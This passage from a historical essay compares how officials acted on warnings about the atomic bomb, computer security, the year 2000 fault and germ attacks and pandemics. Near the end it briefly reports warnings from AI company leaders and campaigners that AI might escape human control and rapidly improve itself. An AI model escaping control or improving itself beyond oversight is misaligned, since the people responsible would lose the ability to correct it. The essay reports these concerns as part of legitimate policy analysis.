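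After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park agreement. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for a photograph of it, which Churchill supplied in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

In the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, Szilard began to ask what the bomb was for. He wrote a memorandum that warned of an arms race with the Soviet Union and suggested that the government delay using the bomb, work towards international control, and set up a cabinet-level committee that would hear the scientists. Einstein wrote him an introduction, though Szilard couldn't tell him what the memorandum was about because of secrecy. Eleanor Roosevelt gave Szilard an appointment for 8 May, but the President died on 12 April. Szilard knew nobody who knew Truman, but he reasoned that so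 large a project must employ somebody from Kansas City, near Truman's home. Three days later he had an appointment at the White House.

Truman's staff sent Szilard on to James Byrnes in South Carolina. Truman had chosen Byrnes as the next Secretary of State, and Byrnes was already the President's representative on the Interim Committee, which was advising Stimson on the bomb. Szilard thought Byrnes might run atomic energy after the war. He argued that the government should not reveal the bomb, even by testing it, until it had a postwar policy. Byrnes said that Congress would want to see something for its two billion dollars. Groves had told him that Russia had no uranium. Byrnes also thought the bomb might make the Russians more manageable, and that Szilard, as a Hungarian, should want them out of Hungary. Szilard wrote that he was "rarely as depressed" as when he walked back to the station.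 Years later he conceded that Byrnes was partly right, because a government makes policy only under pressure and a secret bomb would have created none.

Arthur Compton, who directed the project in Chicago, where Szilard worked, appointed a committee under the physicist James Franck. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), completed on 11 June, opposed a surprise attack on Japan however likely or unlikely international control was. If control was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed. If control was impossible, the report argued, the United States should delay revealing the bomb and use the time to lengthen its lead. The one exception was that if Congress would not pay for further work without a demonstration, delay might be a mistake.

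Franck and colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies were called. They suggested controlling atomic weapons by rationing uranium ore or accounting for every pound mined, and presented these as preliminary ideas for statesmen and lawyers to study. The only other protection they could think of was to disperse America's cities and industry, which they recognized would sound extreme.

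The scientists' warnings also came too late. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee had concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. On 16 June the committee's four scientific advisers, among them Compton, Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials therefore had conflicting advice from eminent physicists. Szilard never found out whether Stimson saw the Franck Report, though a military censor did see it and inked out a sentence.

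Szilard now wanted the scientists to object on moral grounds. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), signed by Szilard and 69 others, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused. The final version was dated 17 July, the day after the first test. Some of the chemists had refused to sign an earlier version and told Szilard that the only question was whether the bomb would save more lives than it took.

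Franck and some others would sign Szilard's petition only if it went through official channels, and Szilard gave in. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols on 24 July, with a poll of 150 scientists in which the most popular choice was a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender before full use. Nichols delivered the papers to Groves the next day. Groves kept them until 1 August, then sent them to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed them as secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Truman was abroad, and neither he nor Stimson saw them before the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

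### From warner to suspect

While Szilard was collecting signatures, Groves was looking for evidence against him. In *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, Groves (1945) asked Cherwell what he and Szilard had discussed in Washington in 1943. Gene Dannen, who has published the letters, explains that if Szilard had mentioned anything secret, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness" and that Szilard had refused to discuss even a matter that came from their work together at Oxford. Cherwell added that Szilard was always fixated on the international consequences, but that he had not taken Szilard very seriously and could not recall him offering a solution.

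Groves had some reason to be irritated with Szilard, who had gone over the Army's head to the White House and given a secret paper to Byrnes. Groves complained that Byrnes did not know how to handle secret papers. A wartime project cannot let every physicist decide whom to tell. But the Army went well beyond protecting technical information. After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition, which contained no design secrets, and Groves wanted it classified again. In a letter to Szilard, an intelligence officer guessed that this was because readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. Dannen also found lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", many with the date their employment ended. He infers that somebody used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible, though the lists do not prove it.

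Szilard had himself pressed for secrecy in 1939, against Fermi's wishes, and that secrecy later kept his warnings from people who might have supported them. There was also good reason to fear a leak. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who had not sought a meeting with any president, was passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union in 1945, and the British did not catch him until 1950.

### Whether a bomb would set fire to the air

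In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, another of the Hungarian physicists, asked his colleagues at Berkeley whether a bomb might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough heat to ignite the surrounding air, the fire could spread over the whole earth. Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell Compton. Hans Bethe checked Teller's figures and found unjustified assumptions. He said in 1982 that he had not believed the idea for a minute and would not have made the trip, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Compton was more impressed, and Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton treated the question as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a laboratory of their own.

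Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later worked through the problem. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy, chiefly as radiation. They found that even under assumptions that strongly favoured fusion, the losses were larger at every temperature they considered. The narrowest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could reach, and other losses would have widened it. In their 1946 report, they still called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence weak. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers that they refuted the danger fairly definitively.

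The public learned of this concern in 1959 from the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. By her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the earth was greater than about three in a million, and calculations had put it slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million. When the physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In a letter partly reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

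Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced the figure of three in a million, because the physicists had compared energies, not estimated probabilities. But Compton never corrected Buck, though that would have been easy, and Kent infers that he probably did state the figure. He could have given it without calculating it, either by naming a limit on acceptable risk in conversation or by attaching a number afterwards to a reassuring result. Acting at that threshold would have meant accepting an expected loss of about 7,000 of the 2.3 billion people then alive, fewer than the war killed on an average day, though this leaves out everyone who would never have been born.

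This warning was checked competently. The people who worried could do the calculations themselves, so nobody had to persuade a minister. The answer was reassuring and the project did not have to change, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had been bad. Buck quoted Compton as preferring Nazi slavery to the end of mankind, but Compton was less scrupulous about a smaller risk. In 1942 he let Fermi build the first reactor under a football stand at the University of Chicago, knowing that a runaway reaction in the city would be a disaster, and did not tell the university's president. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes his explanation that the president could only have said no, and that "this answer would have been wrong." The reactor worked safely, which makes the decision look better than it was. People inside a programme are often the only ones able to judge its dangers,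 but they also want it to go ahead.

At the first test, in New Mexico in July 1945, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) records that Groves was annoyed at first but later decided the talk had eased people's nerves. The weather was a more practical danger, because detonating the bomb during a storm would have heavily contaminated the surrounding area. The leaders waited a few hours for the storm to pass, but they would not wait much longer because Truman was about to start negotiating with Stalin at Potsdam.

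### Was the enemy what mattered?

| Warning | Rival power | What the warners wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein, 1939 | Germany | A contact, uranium and private money | A committee and $6,000 |
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Germany | An early start and a test of the critical size | An expert committee, then a programme |
| Teller, 1942 | None | A calculation | A calculation |
| Bohr, 1944 | Soviet Union, in future | An approach to the Soviets before use | A refusal and an inquiry into Bohr |
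| Szilard and Byrnes, 1945 | Soviet Union, in future | Delay, and a policy on control | Nothing |
| Franck Report, 1945 | Any other nuclear power | No surprise attack | No reply that Szilard knew of |
| Petition, 1945 | Any other nuclear power | Surrender terms first | A place in the files |

The presence of an enemy does not by itself explain which warnings governments heard. The warning that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere got a hearing, although it involved no enemy. The warnings of 1944 and 1945 had little effect, although they did involve an enemy, or at least a likely one. The Franck Report described Pearl Harbor "repeated in thousandfold magnification" in every major city. Earlier warnings that named Germany also got little attention at first. The American government took the bomb seriously only after two failed approaches to the Navy, a letter from Albert Einstein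 and a British report.

Officials' responses to the atomic scientists probably depended more on what the scientists asked for than on whether an enemy was behind the danger. When the scientists warned about Germany, they wanted the government to arm itself, as governments at war do anyway, so an official could accept their advice without giving up anything he wanted. In their later warnings, they wanted the government to hold back a weapon that was nearly ready. That kind of advice would be just as hard to accept if the danger came from an enemy.

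The scientists' standing explains less than one might expect about why some warnings succeeded and others failed, because they were foreigners in every case. Briggs dissolved one committee because of its foreign members, the British barred Frisch and Peierls from another for the same reason, and Byrnes brought up Szilard's Hungarian origins. Being foreign made every warning harder to deliver, including the ones that succeeded.

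Secrecy was the main limit on whom the scientists could warn. In 1939 Szilard could try the Navy, a chemical company and an economist with friends in the White House. By 1945 he believed the President was the only official outside the project he was entitled to approach, and anyone who bypassed the Army looked like a security risk. Congress and the public might have supported him, but they did not know there was anything to discuss. Secrecy cannot explain, however, why the warnings that got through were rejected. Bohr spoke to Roosevelt and Churchill in person, Szilard had a long talk with Byrnes, and all three politicians turned them down.

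Timing matters most for the Franck Report, which came ten days after the Interim Committee's decision, and for the petition, which reached Groves three weeks after he began building a case against its author. It matters much less for Bohr, whose warning came almost a year early.

The government could start on the German danger with $2,000 of graphite and spend more as the results came in. The leaders could see no equally small first step towards international control that would keep the secret intact, and perhaps there was none. Telling Stalin that the bomb existed would have been easy but irreversible. Cherwell remembered no solution from Szilard because the scientists did not have a finished one, and any solution needed the consent of the Soviet government, which neither Roosevelt nor Churchill trusted. This seems to me the best explanation of Bohr's failure, though it does not excuse the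 inquiry into him. It fits the petition less well, since publishing surrender terms needed nobody's consent, and officials either disagreed with the petition or regarded the matter as closed.

### The plans for international control

The scientists had more success once the atomic bomb was no longer secret. In the autumn of 1945 the War Department tried to pass the May-Johnson bill on atomic energy after a single day of hearings. Officers had asked the physicists to keep quiet, and the physicists had assumed that delicate negotiations were under way. When Compton told them that the department only wanted to avoid "unnecessary discussions" in Congress, Szilard went to the newspapers. He and the physicist Edward Condon lobbied congressmen and cabinet members, colleagues at other laboratories joined in, and the bill never reached the floor of the House. Szilard's manner and foreign background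 had not changed, which supports the view that secrecy had been a large part of his earlier trouble, although blocking a bill is also much easier than stopping a weapon in wartime.

International control also became a respectable policy. Stimson had come to believe that without an offer of partnership the Soviet Union would begin "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character" (quoted by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office). Byrnes still saw the bomb as a diplomatic asset, but in December he went to Moscow, where the foreign ministers proposed a United Nations commission that would work in stages, from exchanging basic science to inspection. Time's *International Safety in a Package* reported that leading senators had already objected to this order because the United States would give away information before it had any safeguards.

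In March 1946 a government committee endorsed the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, or *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which Oppenheimer had helped to write. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international agency take over the dangerous activities and leave the rest to nations and private researchers. It accepted that this would end the American monopoly sooner, and argued that secret national programmes would be a constant source of fear. Less than two years earlier, Roosevelt and Churchill had ordered inquiries into Bohr for proposing something similar.

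The American government had therefore accepted a warning about its own technology without a disaster on its own soil. But this is only a partial counterexample. The plan let the United States keep its bombs while the agency took shape over several years, so officials could support it without giving up anything immediately. Bernard Baruch, who presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June, added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and by the end of 1946 the negotiations had stalled. It is impossible to say whether Washington would have carried out the plan if Moscow had accepted it.

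The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In 1945 Groves had expected the Soviets to need twenty years, according to OSTI, while Franck and his colleagues had thought other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four. The scientists' estimate was much closer, although they had not allowed for the help Fuchs was giving the Soviets.

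## What counts as acting on a warning

Whether Roosevelt acted on Einstein's letter depends on what counts as acting. He appointed a uranium committee in October 1939, but the American government did very little about a German bomb until 1941. Most histories of warning contain the same ambiguity. One writer says officials heeded a warning because the president signed a directive, while another says they ignored it because the danger remained.

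It helps to separate five degrees of response, which run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding.

| Degree | What officials do | What they may leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention** | Read, discuss or repeat the warning | Everything else |
| **Study** | Pay someone to find out whether it is true and what would help | Following the findings |
| **Organisation** | Make a named office responsible | Giving the office staff or authority |
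| **Money** | Fund repairs, research, stockpiles or new units | Spending it on things that reduce the danger |
| **Restriction** | Limit who may build, sell or use the technology, and how | Enforcing the limits |

A higher degree of action is not always better. A study was enough to answer the warning that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because physicists worked out that it could not, and restricting a harmless technology would be a serious mistake. The five degrees also don't measure whether the harm became less likely. That requires separate evidence, since officials can reach the fourth degree and still leave people no safer.

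### Computers

In 1967 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, was planning the ARPANET, a network that would let scientists at different sites share data. That April Willis Ware, who ran the computer science department at RAND, a research institute funded by the Air Force, warned that shared computers would leak secrets. *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) went through such a system part by part. A spy could tap the lines, an operator could replace the program that guarded the files, an engineer could rewire the machine to bypass its protections, and an ingenious user could figure out how the software worked and quietly alter it. Ware treated protecting private information as a trade-off between what it was worth to an outsider and what its owner would pay to keep it, and he did not ask anyone to stop building shared systems.

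ARPA's deputy director, Stephen Lukasik, took the paper to the network's chief scientist, Lawrence Roberts. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, Roberts begged him not to add a security requirement, comparing it to telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles. Roberts also thought the Russians would need decades to build anything similar. Kaplan agrees that they did, but by 1986 West German hackers were breaking into American military computers and selling what they found to the KGB.

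Postponing security may have been reasonable in 1967, but nobody set a date to revisit the decision, and engineers then built vast networks with no provision for security. The British scholar David Collingridge later described this as a general dilemma, in which the need to change a technology becomes clear only after the technology has become hard to change.

Ware did get a study, by a committee he chaired for the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. By his own account in *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (2000), the committee's report launched computer security within the Defense Department. The Pentagon kept the report classified for nine years, so most people who designed or bought civilian computers could not read it. In *Security and Privacy in the 80s* (1980), Ware recalled that progress outside a few defence installations had been very slow into the 1970s. Businesses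 began to worry after a few fires and bombings, and after sprinklers drenched some computers.

Ware's warning took sixteen years to reach a president, and it did so through a film. On 4 June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Four days later he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. A week later Vessey told him, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." Ware had advised the screenwriters, who doubted that a military computer would be open to public phone lines. He told them that some officers left a port open so that they could work from home at weekends.

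Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off the meetings that led to a presidential directive, NSDD-145, fifteen months later. Documents from the time suggest the film was less decisive. The CIA's copy of a draft *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) has a cover note, dated 7 September 1983, about a small group that was rewriting a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, and the main change was to add computers. That November, in *Computer Security Within NSA*, the agency's director, Faurer (1983), agreed that the worries in the press were well founded, but the NSA had opened a computer security centre two years earlier. The film may well have hurried or widened the revision, and it could do so because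 officials already had an answer to the president's question and a policy to rewrite.

On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It created a cabinet-level steering group and a committee under it, and made the NSA's director the "national manager", with power to examine government systems and approve their security standards. According to Kaplan, this would have put every computer in America, even personal ones, under the NSA. The directive's text is narrower, telling officials only to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies. But *Computer Security Act of 1987*, an account by the privacy campaign group EPIC, describes a second directive that did extend the agency's authority beyond the government.

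Congress objected to an intelligence agency having such power. In 1987 it gave the security of unclassified civilian systems to the standards agency now called NIST and limited the NSA to technical advice. Few people in this dispute denied the danger. Congress's own auditors had called the directive a positive step in GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). The two sides disagreed about who should be responsible for the problem, and while they argued it dropped out of high-level politics for about a dozen years. The NSA also had a conflict of interest. Kaplan says its managers were reluctant to repair flaws in widely sold computers because the agency was using them to spy on foreign governments that had the same machines.

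The next push came from Eligible Receiver 97, a June 1997 exercise in which an NSA team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban attackers. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, describes how the team used ordinary equipment and tools from the internet to break into Defense Department networks and seriously degrade military command. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said the defenders were on the run by the third day, although the attackers had used only about 30 per cent of what they had. In February 1998 real intruders, who turned out to be teenagers, got into military computers. According to a Department of Defense briefing, the intrusions confirmed the exercise's findings, and the department still had no effective warning system. In December 1998 the Pentagon set up its first joint command for defending networks, a forerunner of today's Cyber Command.

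An exercise can mix real events with invented ones, and officials tend to remember both. The team broke into military networks, but it did not turn off any city's power. One phase assumed that people who received an email about a failure of the 911 emergency line would all ring 911 and overload it. The sceptic George Smith called this naive in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), since many people had no email and many others would recognise a hoax. He also traced the origin of a famous claim that Pentagon computers suffered 250,000 intrusions in 1995. The department had received about 500 reports, guessed that victims reported only 0.2 per cent of intrusions, and multiplied by 500. An executive at a company that sold computer security was a main author of a report that urged $580 million of spending on research into it.

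The security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and the CIA's director was using the phrase by 1996, according to Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf*. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then Secretary of Defense, predicted a cyberattack that would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life". RealClearPolicy's *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't* (2020) still called this attack mythical almost three decades after the first warnings. Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, compared such scenarios with the history of blackouts, bombing and natural disasters, in which people and economies mostly coped better than the scenarios assume.

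The forecast of a single crippling blow therefore failed, at least on the suggested timescale, while Ware's less dramatic forecast that outsiders would get into shared systems and steal from them came true many times. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) reports a common criticism that the fixation on physical catastrophe distracted the United States from the threat it faced in 2016, when Russia used hacking to interfere in its election. The sceptics also made mistakes. Smith had argued that computer viruses were nearly useless as weapons, partly because an attacker would need intimate knowledge of the target. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program whose makers had used such knowledge of an Iranian uranium plant to wreck centrifuges there.

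American policy on computer security reached the fourth degree, but much of the money went to offense. Cyber Command's budget rose from $2.7 billion to $7 billion in its first three years, and its attack teams were growing from 900 people to 4,000. *How Leon Panetta's 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' warning shaped Cyber Command* credits Panetta's 2012 speech with influencing the nation's strategy for years. Restriction was much harder to get. A bill to set security standards for power, water and similar companies failed in the Senate in 2012 after business groups fought it, and Panetta's speech two months later did not revive it. Pipeline operators got binding rules in 2021, after criminals shut down the main fuel line to the East Coast.

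### The year 2000 fault

For decades, programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory. On 1 January 2000 their programs might read "00" as 1900, and then miscalculate pensions, reject bank cards or stop. By the mid-1990s consultants were warning of far worse, including failures of power, telephones and air traffic control. Politicians repeated the full range of predictions. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee on the subject, as saying in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession. Views within the government differed, and economists at the U.S. Department of Commerce expected no lasting effect on national output.

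Officials responded to the Year 2000 warning more fully than to almost any other. The Senate voted unanimously to create Bennett's committee on 2 April 1998, according to the committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, and gave it a closing date. President Clinton appointed John Koskinen to coordinate the work from the White House, and bank regulators set deadlines for the banks. Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999) put the federal government's bill at $8.4 billion. The country as a whole spent more than $100 billion.

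The most alarming possibility was that Russia's missile-warning computers would go blank or falsely show an American attack. To guard against this, the two governments seated Russian officers beside American ones at an Air Force base in Colorado over the New Year, where they watched the same American warning data and had telephone lines to Moscow. During the watch they saw Russia fire short-range missiles at Chechnya, and nobody mistook them for anything else. The watch cost so little that even a tiny chance of an accidental war justified it. In 2000 the two presidents agreed to open a permanent centre of the same kind, but it never opened.

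Very little went wrong when the year 2000 began. The Los Angeles Times' *Anticipated Computer Chaos Is a No-Show* (2000) began, "The world did not come to an end." The faults officials found were mostly minor, and technicians quickly repaired them. UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) reported that less than twelve hours after the new year reached the American mainland, officials were facing questions about whether the predictions had been overblown.

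### Whether the repair was needed

A warning that people heed looks mistaken afterwards, because the harm does not happen. This is called the prevention paradox, though epidemiologists also use that term for a measure that helps a population greatly while doing little for each person in it. January 2000 would have been quiet in the United States whether the repairs had averted a disaster or none was ever coming. The quiet is therefore not evidence for either view, and it does not show, as Koskinen claimed, that the work had succeeded.

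Countries that made few repairs provide a better test, since chaos there would have shown what the others had avoided. Members of Congress had named Russia, China and Italy as likely to suffer most. In August 1999 the American embassy in Moscow reported that the Russian defence ministry had not checked its programs line by line because it lacked time. Yet according to Nextgov, these countries came through well, as did others that had spent much less than the United States. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), called the lack of disruption abroad somewhat surprising. Many small American firms had also done little, and there was no wave of failures among them.

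Koskinen answered that poorer countries relied less on computers and that those that started late could use repairs others had already worked out, according to USINFO (2000), a US government information service. American companies also did some of the work abroad. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, an article reposted by the Cult Education Institute, reports that Motorola paid overtime to support paging and radio networks in Italy. Senator Bennett added that many people abroad had problems but were too embarrassed to mention them, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. People could keep quiet about a faulty payroll, but they could hardly have hidden a national power failure.

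How much the comparison proves depends on how separate those countries really were. In an invented example, an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the unrepaired fault was severe or mild. If it was mild, quiet in the countries that did little is certain. If it was severe, suppose that the chance of quiet there was only 1 in 5. The observer should then put the chance that it was severe at

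0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1) ≈ 17 per cent

But if borrowed repairs and scarce computers meant that even a severe fault had an 80 per cent chance of passing quietly, the probability that the fault was severe is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1), or about 44 per cent. The observer started at 50 per cent and has learned almost nothing. Koskinen's explanations are plausible enough to weaken the test, though they explain the quiet in poor countries better than in Italy, which had plenty of computers.

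The dispute is easier to settle for particular systems than for the whole repair. When engineers set test machines' clocks forward, many programs failed, so somebody had to fix them, but not necessarily by checking every system in advance. Suppose that checking a system costs 1 unit and that 1 unchecked system in 10 would fail. If a failure would cost 500 units, as it might at a power station, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 0.2 per cent, so the system should be checked. If staff could fix the failure afterwards for 5 units, checking is worthwhile only above 20 per cent, so it is cheaper to wait. American organisations often checked both kinds of system because they feared lawsuits as well as faults. The warning was probably right that a great many programs would fail but wrong that this threatened civilisation, and the United States probably paid for more prevention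 than it needed.

### Biological attack and pandemics

Bill Clinton read Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), about an attack on New York with a genetically engineered virus, and asked his staff whether it could happen, much as Reagan had asked about *WarGames*. In April 1998 he heard from a group of scientists at the White House, and in May he announced a plan to stockpile medicines. Congress provided $51 million for the first year. As in Reagan's case, the president's staff had something ready to propose. They were already worried about germ weapons because in 1995 Iraq had admitted making them and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had tried to spread anthrax, had killed people on the Tokyo underground with nerve gas.

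In Dark Winter, a two-day exercise in June 2001, former officials and politicians played the National Security Council, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. The organisers told them that someone had released smallpox in three states. The players soon ran short of vaccine, and within two simulated weeks there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths. The disease spread this fast largely because the organisers assumed that each early patient would infect ten others, and epidemiologists objected that past outbreaks pointed to a much lower number. As with the emails in Eligible Receiver, the exercise was better evidence that officials lacked vaccine and clear authority than that a real epidemic would unfold this way.

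Three months later somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly $600 million to about $4 billion in a year, and the government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American. The government also overreached. Before the invasion of Iraq, it planned to vaccinate up to half a million health workers because it thought Iraq might have smallpox, which turned out to be wrong. Fewer than 40,000 accepted, and some of those vaccinated developed heart inflammation.

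Much of the money went to laboratories. The number of American laboratories registered to work with dangerous germs at the second-highest level of containment roughly tripled between 2004 and 2008, and congressional auditors complained that no agency was responsible for tracking them all or judging the combined risk. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright and other critics argued that the expansion made an attack or an accident more likely, because more people now had the germs and the training to use them. The letters supported this argument, because the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He killed himself before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

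Accidents also supported the critics. In 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and in 2015 the Army discovered that it had been sending live spores to other laboratories for years. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Defenders of the laboratories reply that nobody can develop a vaccine without handling the germ. Both sides have a point. The sensible question is how many laboratories the research needs, and the government did not ask it before paying for them.

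Officials also came closest to restricting work in biology. After the anthrax letters, Congress required background checks for people who handle listed germs. In 2014 the White House stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous, though it lifted the halt three years later. These rules applied mainly to registered or federally funded laboratories, which matters to people who now fear that AI could help someone outside those laboratories make a weapon.

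In 2005 George W. Bush read a history of the 1918 influenza, and that autumn he asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for another pandemic. When a new influenza arrived in 2009, the government handed out about 85 million protective masks from its stockpile. The outbreak was milder than officials had feared, and the government did not replace most of the masks.

From January to August 2019 the health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which travellers brought an influenza virus home from China. Its planners projected 110 million American cases and 586,000 deaths. Officials disagreed about which agency was in charge, states could not get supplies, and the country could not make enough masks. The draft report, dated October 2019, quite accurately described several of the following spring's failures. That month an international index ranked the United States first among 195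 countries for epidemic readiness. The draft came about two months before the first known cases of Covid-19, which left time to buy masks but not to build a factory.

More than a million Americans died of Covid-19. The CDC's first test was faulty, hospitals ran out of masks, and agencies quarrelled over authority, as they had in the exercise. But government scientists had worked for years on vaccines against related viruses and knew how to hold the virus's key protein in the right shape. That helped companies begin human trials in March 2020 and win authorisation for vaccines in December, far faster than for any earlier vaccine. The prior warnings had led the government to fund research, which keeps its value, but had done much less for stockpiles and lines of authority, which decay unless somebody renews them every year.

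South Korea mishandled an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015, and 38 people died. Its government then changed the law so that officials could approve new tests in an emergency. In early 2020, South Korea was testing thousands of people a day while the Americans were still repairing their test. South Korea seems to have learned more from a small real disaster than the United States did from several well-made exercises, although the two countries also differ in size, politics and much else.

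### Why the responses differed

Four factors might explain why officials went further in one case than in another.

| | Computer security | Year 2000 fault | Germs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vivid demonstration** | A film, an exercise with real break-ins, then real intruders | Any programmer could move a clock forward | Novels and exercises, then the anthrax letters |
| **Known remedy** | Partial, and never finished | Find the dates and correct them | Vaccines for some known diseases, not for a new one |
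| **An office that owned the problem** | Disputed between the NSA and civilian agencies | One coordinator and one Senate committee | Several agencies, each with a part |
| **Industry** | Fought binding standards | Mostly paid for its own repairs | Wanted contracts; some scientists opposed limits on research |

Vivid demonstrations reliably brought attention, but the later steps depended on other things. Two presidents took up a danger because of a story, and in both cases specialists inside the government already had a proposal. Anyone hoping to repeat this should probably work on the proposal first, since nobody can control which stories reach a president. Stories and exercises also shape the response. *The Cobra Event* and Dark Winter were about deliberate attacks, and for a while smallpox and anthrax got more money than influenza, which kills people every winter.

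A known remedy seems to have mattered more. Everyone understood what repairing a date meant and could tell when they had finished. The warning was also as precise as Dahl thinks a warning should be. Protecting against hackers or new diseases is never finished, and officials tire of paying for it, especially when a quiet year or a mild outbreak makes the earlier spending look wasted. The prevention paradox does most harm in these cases. The masks used in 2009 had to be replaced, whereas the date repairs were complete by January 2000, so it no longer mattered if people thought they had been unnecessary.

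Ownership and industry resistance are harder to separate from the kind of remedy needed. One person can easily be put in charge of a job that ends on a known date. Because companies would have suffered the failures themselves, they did not resist repairing their own programs. A power company that neglects its security, or a laboratory that lets a germ escape, leaves much of the harm to other people, so it has less reason to pay for prevention and more reason to lobby against it. Resistance also came from outside industry. In the computer case, the strongest resistance to particular remedies came at various times from ARPA's engineers, civil libertarians in Congress and the NSA itself.

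Three cases cannot show which factor was decisive. Even if each factor is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most three. The year 2000 fault was favourable on all four factors and also had a deadline that nobody could postpone, which may have mattered more than any of the four. All three cases are mainly American and, like Clarke and Eddy's, are famous and judged in hindsight. They also cannot show that governments won't restrict a profitable technology before it does great harm. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. The manufacturers disputed this, and no security agency was responsible for the problem. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, and in 1987 governments signed a treaty to cut production of the gases.

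## Who warns about AI and how far officials trust them

The companies that made the gases in spray cans disputed the warning about the ozone layer, but some of the companies that make advanced AI are warning about it themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind run three of the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI systems. In May 2023 all three signed a statement calling for action against the risk of human extinction from AI. Officials have reason to listen to them because few people know the technology better, but also to be suspicious, since few have more money at stake in what governments do about it.

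### The warners and their routes to officials

For years, most people who warned that AI might escape human control were outside researchers such as Yudkowsky, who wrote largely for readers without official power. By 2023 campaigners were warning a wider audience. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had appeared in a documentary about the dangers of social media, considered AI worse than nuclear weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington rushing to put guardrails on AI* quotes Raskin from a talk that March: "Nukes don't make stronger nukes, but AI makes stronger AI." His argument assumes that AI will rapidly improve itself, which sceptics dispute.

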